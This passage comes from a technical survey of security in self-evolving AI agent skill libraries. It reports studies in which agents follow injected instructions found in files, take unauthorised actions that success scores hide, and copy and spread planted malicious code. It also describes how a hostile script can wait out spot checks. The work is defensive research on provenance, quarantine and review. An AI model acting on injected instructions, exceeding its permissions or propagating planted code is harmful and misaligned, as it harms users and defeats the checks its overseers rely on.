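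Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that accepts a new pattern only if it comes from at least three users and three distinct clusters of records, with no source supplying the majority. It blocked all 25 poisoned candidates from a single cluster and accepted the one legitimate candidate they tried. One legitimate case is too few to show how much useful learning the defence would block, and an attacker with several accounts might satisfy the rule.

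They also warn of a feedback loop, though they didn't measure it. Once a poisoned skill is in use, later agents follow it, and their runs appear to confirm it. For the invoice skill, all 73 runs of the script rely on a single reading of the documentation page, so they don't count as 73 sources agreeing about the host.

### Approval that the skill remembers too broadly

The user's own approval can have a similar effect. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) studies an agent that learns from praise and correction, with no attacker involved in the learning. The study used OpenClaw with MetaClaw, a framework that writes skills from finished conversations.

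For each of five tasks, a simulated user held 12 conversations with the agent. In each, the user asked it to read a file or message and complete the task described there, then thanked it. The researchers then gave the agent new material containing a similar instruction from a third party. This time, the user asked only for a report or summary, so the agent should have ignored the instruction.

| Model | Followed the instruction before learning | After learning skills |
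|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% |

The agents had learned to carry out instructions in files, but not that they should do so only when the user asks. MetaClaw supplied GPT-OSS-120B with 17 learned skills for the task of creating files on a shared drive, and none required the user's authorisation. On a similar task, Qwen3.8-27B's learned skills included an instruction to check with the user, and the agent followed none of the 40 injected instructions. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of adding skills, produced increases of 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points.

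Control experiments on one task support this explanation. Praise for completing embedded tasks raised the rate from 0% to 35.8%. Adding 12 conversations in which the agent read files with no embedded task barely changed the rate, which was 35.0%. When the added files contained embedded tasks and the user praised the agent for not completing them, the rate fell to 5.8%. The agents in the main experiment saw only requests that authorised the embedded task, so a company's agent that also sees requests that don't might do better.

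A success score can hide unauthorised actions. GPT-OSS-20B was supposed to summarise an email and send the summary to a colleague. After learning, it delivered the summary in 97.5% of conversations, up from 44.2%, but in 62.5% of them it also added someone to a channel without permission. A verifier that checked only for the summary would have recorded only the large improvement.

Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers marked tool output as outside text and told two agents to require the user's authorisation, the rate fell from 97.5% to 47.5% for the agent with learned skills. Permissions that the harness derives from the user's request don't depend on what the agent has learned. A request for a summary wouldn't include permission to change a channel's membership, no matter how often the user had praised such changes.

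The experiments were short and used simulated services. They tested written skills, which a model interprets, so they apply more directly to a SKILL.md file than to the invoice script. A script won't follow an instruction in a PDF unless its code passes that text to a model or interpreter, but the agent that calls the script might.

### Rank or authority

One response to this evidence is to let use affect only which skill the agent chooses. Several designs are similarly cautious. *Skilldex* (2026), a registry for skills, reserves its verified tier for Anthropic's official skills and offers no automatic way to earn it, on the grounds that star ratings and promotion ladders lose their meaning as scores inflate. In *Skill-as-API* (2026), which governs agents that call one another's skills, successful use doesn't build trust. A calling agent drops a tier after three failures in a row or after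 completing a joint project, so that access doesn't outlast the work that required it.

If the harness gives every skill the session's full permissions, the top-ranked skill can use all of them. An attacker might also make a good skill fail so that it drops in the ranking and leaves a poisoned one at the top. Confining the effect of repeated use to ranking is therefore safe only if something else already limits each skill's authority.

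Other designs give more weight to a skill's record of successful use. Jiang and colleagues suggest moving a skill from supervised to autonomous execution after repeated reliable runs, within permissions set beforehand, and demoting it after a single violation. Bhardwaj goes further by combining usage history and reviews with other evidence in a single score, which a company can use to decide what to install. A score of 0.75 puts a skill in the top level, called "formally verified". The level depends only on the total score, so popularity could make up for a missing proof unless the weights prevent it.

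*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) lets a skill draft actions, act with approval, act with spot checks, or act freely with an audit afterwards, depending on its autonomy level. Only a person can raise that level, but an automatic controller can lower it after a serious failure. The paper doesn't specify how other outcomes should affect the level.

The strongest argument for supervising a skill less as it is used more is that people stop reading repeated approval prompts. If they only did spot checks, they might do each one more carefully.

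The argument against raising a script's trust label after repeated clean use is that an attacker can wait. If the threshold is 73 clean trials, a hostile script only has to do nothing harmful for 73 trials. Suppose the harness limits each invoice to $2,000 and, after the threshold, the bookkeeper checks one invoice in ten at random. If the script then starts sending bad invoices, and checking a bad invoice always reveals it, the script will send ten on average by the time one is caught. The company could lose about $20,000, and a longer clean record wouldn't reduce that amount.

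A fixed behaviour bound can limit the loss while still letting use matter. Let B be the most the skill may ever do and Aₜ what it may do without approval after t verified trials. The harness can enlarge Aₜ as evidence accumulates, provided that

Aₜ ⊆ B

and that no number of trials changes B. As with a tested script, the company should set B by the loss it could afford. If it can't afford $20,000, it needs a lower limit on invoices or more frequent checks. If it can, the clean record helps establish that ordinary faults are rare enough to make spot checks worthwhile.

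This is the better policy for scripts whose limits the harness can enforce. For a packaged skill that acts through the agent's general tools, a record of use can safely affect little more than ranking. In either case, the record should belong to one exact version, as a test result does. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that approval in the current format attaches to the skill's identity, so someone who changes the skill's contents inherits the approval. A success count attached to that identity would carry over in the same way. Zep avoids part of this problem by linking each use to a version.

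After checking 73 invoices to a varied set of clients against its own account, the company could reasonably replace individual approvals with spot checks for invoices up to $2,000. The host and account number would still have to match the contract on every run.

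## Copies, edits and withdrawal

The invoice skill's test record and its 73 clean runs apply to only one version of the script, but skill libraries change all the time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes systems that refine, merge and remove stored skills as feedback arrives. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) merges a new skill into an existing one whenever their embeddings are close enough.

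Suppose a colleague asks the agent to chase clients who haven't paid. The agent reads the invoice skill and adapts it into a new script, the reminder skill. It keeps the lines that contact the billing service, replaces the PDF with a list of overdue invoices, and takes the wording from the company's own template. The agent never opens the documentation page in this session. If the harness counted only the documents the agent read, the reminder skill would start at level 2.

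### Rules for edits, merges, copies and calls

To prevent this, the lowest-source rule has to count the skills in the agent's context as well as the documents. The invoice skill has level 0, so the reminder skill gets level 0 too. The same rule, with small changes, covers the other cases.

| Event | Origin label | Test record | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a skill | The lowest of the old version and everything that could have influenced the edit | Starts again | No more than before without a new decision |
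| The system merges two skills | The lowest of both skills and anything else the merging model read | Starts again | A new manifest, not the two old ones added together |
| The agent imitates a skill | The lowest of everything in context, including skills it didn't use | Starts empty | A new manifest |
| One skill calls another | The caller keeps its label, and the result is no more trusted than the called skill | The caller's record names the exact version it calls | The called skill gets no more than the caller has |

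An edit can make a skill safer without raising its origin label. Deleting the debug-logging line from the invoice script improved the behaviour bound, but the page had still influenced the remaining lines. The lineage must also record which version of a skill was copied, because if the agent adapted the reminder skill from the invoice script before that edit, it still writes the API key to a log. Li notes more generally that rollback needs an explicit record of which version replaced which.

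If the library merges the invoice and reminder skills and combines their permissions, the result can read both PDFs and the list of debts on every run, a combination that nobody tested. Merging either skill with a level 2 script would also lower that trusted script to level 0, so it makes sense to merge only skills with the same label. The autoresearch system promotes some skills to standing rules, which appear in every later prompt to the model that writes code. A standing rule at level 0 would put every later skill at level 0, so promoting a skill needs an endorsement. The system's criteria are how often the agent selected a skill and how often the skill was present when the agent set a new best result, and neither provides an endorsement.

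A signature can't replace these rules. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that a summary an agent writes from a hostile page is an authentic output of that agent, so its signature is valid. The paper's system, which covers memory entries rather than skills, records which earlier entries influenced each new one and blocks sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted ancestor. In a simulation with three types of attack and no live model, signatures alone stopped one type and the full system stopped all three.

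For calls, Bhardwaj requires that a called skill have no more capabilities than its caller. In a chain of calls, permissions can then only shrink. With G for the permissions a skill gets, and M and P for its manifest and the company's policy,

G(called) = M(called) ∩ P ∩ G(caller).

The rule that a skill must hold the permissions of any skill it calls prevents it from gaining extra access through the call. But if the reminder skill calls the invoice skill to resend a PDF, the rule means the reminder skill also needs permission to read PDFs. The alternative is to give the caller only the right to make that one call, and to have the harness check the labels on the arguments. Without that check, the arguments could cause the invoice skill to misuse its own permissions, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Bhardwaj has designed a way to enforce the rule during a run but has not yet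 implemented it.

### EVOMAL

An agent can pick up harmful code from a skill that it reads but never runs. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by planting eight skills in a library of 232 ordinary programming tools. Each planted skill combined a useful function with harmful code made to look like a required part of the file. The attacker could publish skills but couldn't see the model, its prompts or its tasks.

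Six models then worked through 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems. For each task, the agent received the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task, which it could read but not call. The researchers also asked it to write a reusable tool, which went into the library.

Every model copied the harmful code into new skills, on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. This added 31 to 64 malicious skills to the original eight, bringing the total to 4.9 to 9.0 times the starting number. Nearly all the copies ran and contacted the researchers' test server, which was on the same machine and received only fake credentials. For every model, a planted skill reached the context on 78.4% of tasks, so the differences between models came from how often they copied it. With a planted skill in context, GPT-OSS-120B copied it 25.9% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 53.3%.

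The researchers selected tasks that mention programming tools, where the planted skills were most relevant. DeepSeek's rate was 41.8% on those tasks and 25.8% on all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The measure also picks up some innocent copying. With the harmful code and its presentation removed from the eight skills, it still registered on 0.7% to 13.7% of tasks, so the attack itself added 18 to 32 percentage points. DeepSeek's rate with no harmful code was 13.7%, which weakens the paper's claim that DeepSeek copies harmful code 11.1% of the time even without the special presentation. Rewriting the descriptions to suit one family of tasks raised the highest rate to 86.7%, but this was on only 15 tasks, where the harmless versions already gave 46.7%.

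Common defences did badly against the copies. A blocklist of the planted names caught none of the 275 copies, because the agent chose new names. A code scanner caught 85%, but only 7% after a minor change to the code. A filter that rejected matching skills when the agent tried to save them kept them all out of the library. However, the harmful code had already run on 49 of the 153 tasks, because the agent tries a skill before saving it. The sandbox therefore has to cover a skill's first run, before the skill has any label.

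### Spread after removal

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues ran five more rounds of tasks. After each round, they replaced a random half of the non-planted skills with skills the agent had just written. In one version, they also removed the planted skills after the first round.

With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced a malicious skill kept rising after the removal and reached 68% in round five, about twice the starting rate. The rate rose by about five points to 29.4% with Gemma-4-31B and stayed roughly the same with Devstral-Small-2. It halved with GPT-OSS and fell almost to zero with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek. SkillJack's poisoned skills also outlasted their sources, but that study didn't find them reproducing.

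The researchers explain the spread with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease:

ρ = c × q × φ.

Here c is the chance that the agent copies a malicious skill after retrieving it, q is the number of times the agent retrieves that skill per round, and φ is the share of new skills that survive into the next round's library. Each malicious skill produces ρ new ones per round on average. Suppose the agent copies 60% of the time, retrieves each malicious skill twice per round, and keeps 90% of what it writes. Then

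ρ = 0.6 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.08,

and 100 malicious skills become about 147 after five rounds. If the agent retrieves each one only once per round, ρ is 0.54, and about five remain.

The next table compares the researchers' estimates with what happened after they removed the planted skills. Observed growth is the average change per round in the share of tasks that produced a malicious skill.

| Model | Share of tasks, first experiment | c × q × φ | Predicted ρ | Observed growth |
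|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 0.442 × 18.25 × 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | 0.317 × 18.50 × 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 0.517 × 16.68 × 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.200 × 6.54 × 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 0.308 × 5.86 × 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 0.450 × 12.30 × 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.46 |

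All six predictions are above 1, but only two models showed growth. Part of the gap comes from the comparison. A rate that starts at about 35% can't grow by more than about 1.24 times per round for five rounds without passing 100%, so Qwen3 could not have matched its prediction.

That doesn't explain DeepSeek, which should have spread the code fast but instead lost more than half of the remaining infection each round. In 765 later task runs, it never retrieved a malicious skill it had written. The researchers had estimated q by adding each of these skills to the original library on its own, where the agent would have found it about 12 times per round. In the real library, the skill competed with everything else DeepSeek had written. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's skills were too specialised to match many tasks and crowded one another out, but they haven't tested which skills crowded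 out the others.

The formula is therefore a poor forecast, but it identifies three places to intervene. The experiment also replaced skills quickly. In a version that left the planted skills in place, DeepSeek's infection didn't grow when the researchers replaced a quarter of the library each round instead of half.

### The signed gate and the counter-prompt

One of the two defences in the study reduces q to zero by dividing the library into two levels. The agent can retrieve skills only from the first level, where a curator signs every skill. Skills that the agent writes go into quarantine.

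The theorem behind this signed quarantine gate depends on four assumptions. First, the search returns a skill only if it has a valid signature over its whole record and appears in a log that the curator controls. Second, the agent can't obtain the signing key, add to the log or persuade the curator to sign its work. Third, no skill leaves quarantine during the period the theorem covers. Fourth, quarantined text doesn't reach the model by another route, such as an error message or a memory summary.

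A malicious copy would then need a forged signature to leave quarantine, and the chance of forging one is negligible. Reusing the signature of an identical approved skill doesn't work either, because the log points to the original and not the copy. So q is effectively zero, and ρ is too, however readily the model copies. This result follows largely from the assumptions, since a skill that nobody can retrieve can't spread. The researchers proved it but didn't test a working gate.

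The theorem doesn't cover a planted skill that the curator has signed by mistake. The agent can retrieve that skill, write a harmful copy and run it during the same task. The copy goes into quarantine, so the infection doesn't build up from round to round, but new tasks keep producing first-generation copies until someone removes the planted skill.

For an agent that learns from its own work, the gate is expensive. Under the theorem's assumptions, the company's agent would write the invoice skill, use it once and never find it again. Voyager would have lost the library that helped it reach diamond tools. The company can have the curator review and release skills, but the guarantee is then only as good as the reviews. If a reviewer misses a share m of malicious skills, the reproduction number becomes

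ρ = m × c × q × φ.

Multiplying the earlier figure of 1.08 by a miss rate of one in ten gives about 0.11, so even an imperfect reviewer could stop the spread. This assumes the misses are independent, but copies of the same code look alike, so a reviewer who misses one may well miss the rest.

Some of the review could be automatic, and a selective library may work better. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, kept new written skills hidden from the agent until they passed a format check, a trial on separate tasks and a model's review, then admitted only those that improved results together. After five rounds, the agent solved 72% of 50 tasks with 37 skills, compared with 50% when it kept all 179. This suggests that screening skills needn't stop an agent from learning. However, the skills came from the same 50 tasks and the experiment had no attacker, so it provides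 little evidence of how well these checks would catch planted code.

The other defence, the counter-prompt, lowers c. It is a short standing instruction to the agent to treat claims of mandatory boilerplate in retrieved code as a possible sign of tampering, and not to copy such material unless the task needs it. In the main experiment, it reduced the rate to 1.8% or less for every model. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15, for Devstral. No model completed significantly fewer tasks.

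| | Signed gate | Counter-prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First infection | Not prevented | Usually prevented |
| Further spread | Prevented, if the assumptions hold | Usually prevented |
| Depends on the model's obedience | No | Yes |
| Evidence | A proof | Tests on six models |
| Main cost | New skills wait for review | Slightly less copying of harmless code |

The wording of the counter-prompt matters. When the researchers kept a general warning but left out the instruction to refuse boilerplate, DeepSeek's rate was still 30% to 31%. The full version held against several rewritten attacks, but nobody tested it against an attacker who had read it and adapted to it. It probably wouldn't stop a wrong host name, because the task needs a host name and a wrong one doesn't look like boilerplate. The gate would at least keep the reminder skill from inheriting a wrong host from an unreviewed invoice skill.

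### Hashes and renewed review

Both the gate and the test record rely on the harness detecting when a skill changes. Bhardwaj proposes a lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every installed skill and stores its hash. The installer recalculates each hash and reports any mismatch. If a script can change after installation, the harness should repeat the check before each run.

Any mismatch should remove the old approval. The agent software Moltis applies this rule to whole repositories, according to its documentation page *Third-Party Skills Security*. Moltis records the hash of the version the user installed. If the local copy changes, it marks every skill in the repository as untrusted and disables them all until the user reviews them again. It also logs each change of trust and has an emergency switch that disables every third-party skill at once.

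The rule is simple, but correcting a spelling mistake in one skill disables all the neighbouring skills, and frequent reviews soon become as routine as approval prompts. Metere's ban on edits during a session avoids this but slows repairs. A company could instead split the review between automated checks and a person. After each edit to the invoice script, the harness reruns the static analysis and the 300 tests, and sends the script to the bookkeeper for review only if the host, the package or the permissions have changed. Neither the agent nor the script can be allowed access to the tests or their answers.

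A hash does not record where the contents came from. The reminder skill shares most of its code with the invoice skill, but their hashes are unrelated, so blocking the invoice skill by its hash would leave the reminder skill running.

### Withdrawing a source and its descendants

Suppose the billing service announces that someone tampered with its documentation page during the week when the agent wrote the invoice skill. The company needs to find everything that the page could have influenced. It can do so if the harness saved a lineage record like this one for every skill:

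```json
{
  "skill": "send_reminder",
  "hash": "fingerprint of this version",
  "origin_level": 0,
  "in_context": ["send_invoice, version 1", "reminder template",
                 "overdue invoice list"],
  "copied_from": ["send_invoice, version 1"],
  "calls": [],
  "replaces": null
}
```

The search starts at the page and follows the links forward, first to skills written with the page in context, then to skills written from or merged with those, and so on. Bhardwaj describes a similar search for skills that depend on a vulnerable one. That search follows declared dependencies, so it would find a script that calls the invoice skill but miss one that imitates it.

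The harness should first quarantine every skill the search finds and stop any scheduled job that runs one of the scripts directly. The company should replace the API key only after that, because a script that is still running could leak the new key too. If the agent rewrites the skills, it should work from the corrected page with the old scripts out of its context, because otherwise the replacements are descendants too.

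Shang and colleagues measured how much a search of this kind recovers, but they studied written advice that lowered performance, not an attack. Without a gate, their agent's success rate fell by 12.3 points from its peak as its library grew. Removing the eight skills at fault recovered 1.7 points, and also removing their descendants raised the recovery to 6.7 points. In one case, removing a faulty skill about Git, the version-control program, left two skills derived from it in the library, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

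With 50 tasks, 1.7 points is less than one task, so these figures are rough. Shang and colleagues call the remaining 5.6 points irrecoverable, which seems too strong. Restoring a backup of the library from the peak would presumably recover that performance, though the agent would lose whatever it had learned since.

The bigger difficulty with lineage is that it can condemn almost everything. Suppose 3% of a library comes from a bad source, the agent writes each new skill with five randomly chosen skills in context, and each generation replaces the one before. If x is the affected share of one generation, the share of the next is

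1 − (1 − x)⁵.

The affected share rises from 3% to 14%, then 53%, then 98%. Real retrieval isn't random and libraries don't turn over completely, but a company that deleted every possible descendant of a single page could lose most of its agent's work.

Quarantine is more practical than deletion because it is reversible. The system in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) records each skill's origin, revisions, audits and results, and can place a risky skill on hold before retiring it. It also keeps a harm count for each skill, which rises whenever the skill is retrieved during a task that ends badly, and retires the skill when the count passes a threshold. A harm count suits faults of unknown origin, but a known bad source is reason enough to act at once. Restricting a skill isn't always enough. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a library that narrows the conditions in which the agent uses a flawed skill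 but cannot delete it, so the flawed text remains in storage.

Once the descendants are in quarantine, the company can sort them by how they are related to the source. Skills that copied or call the invoice script come first, and skills that only had it in context can wait. Ouyang and Hou estimate the strength of each link, which could help with the sorting, but using such estimates to decide which links count is riskier. In their simulation, the strength of a link falls from 0.9 in the first generation to about 0.22 in the fifth, so a cut-off of 0.3 would release the fifth generation even though it still contained the harmful content.

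### Skills with no recorded lineage

Most existing skills have no record of their sources. Shang and colleagues note that current libraries don't store which skills were in context when the agent wrote a new one. Zep can withdraw a skill when someone deletes its sources, but only because it recorded them.

Public collections have the same gap on a much larger scale. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 59% share their name with another skill. They also cite a report from Claude Code users that people distribute skills as copied snapshots, which lose the original repository, path and version. They found copies of a known malicious skill still in one public repository and reported them to the developers. Reading one skill at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because 60% to 78% of the security-relevant links to other skills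 were indirect.

Skills with no lineage should start at level 0, whoever's name is on them, because the harness has no record of whether the agent used trusted files. If the company later learns of a bad source, it can search these skills for exact copies by hash, for near copies by comparing code, and for details such as a host name. None of these searches will reliably find a skill that repeats the same mistake in different words. Dates help more, because a skill saved before the tampering began can't be based on the tampered page. This holds only if the dates come from a log the agent can't edit and the skill's hash hasn't changed since. Skills saved later stay in quarantine until someone reviews them or the agent rebuilds them from known sources.

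Few studies have followed a library after a clean-up of this kind. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey based on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens when the agent starts learning again. (This Chen did not write SkillsMetric or the SkillClaw study.) They point out that an attacker needs only one path to succeed, while a repair has to cover every place where the old influence could return. For the company, those places include the agent's saved memories and standing rules, the scheduled jobs on its servers, and any copy of the reminder skill that a colleague has taken to another machine.
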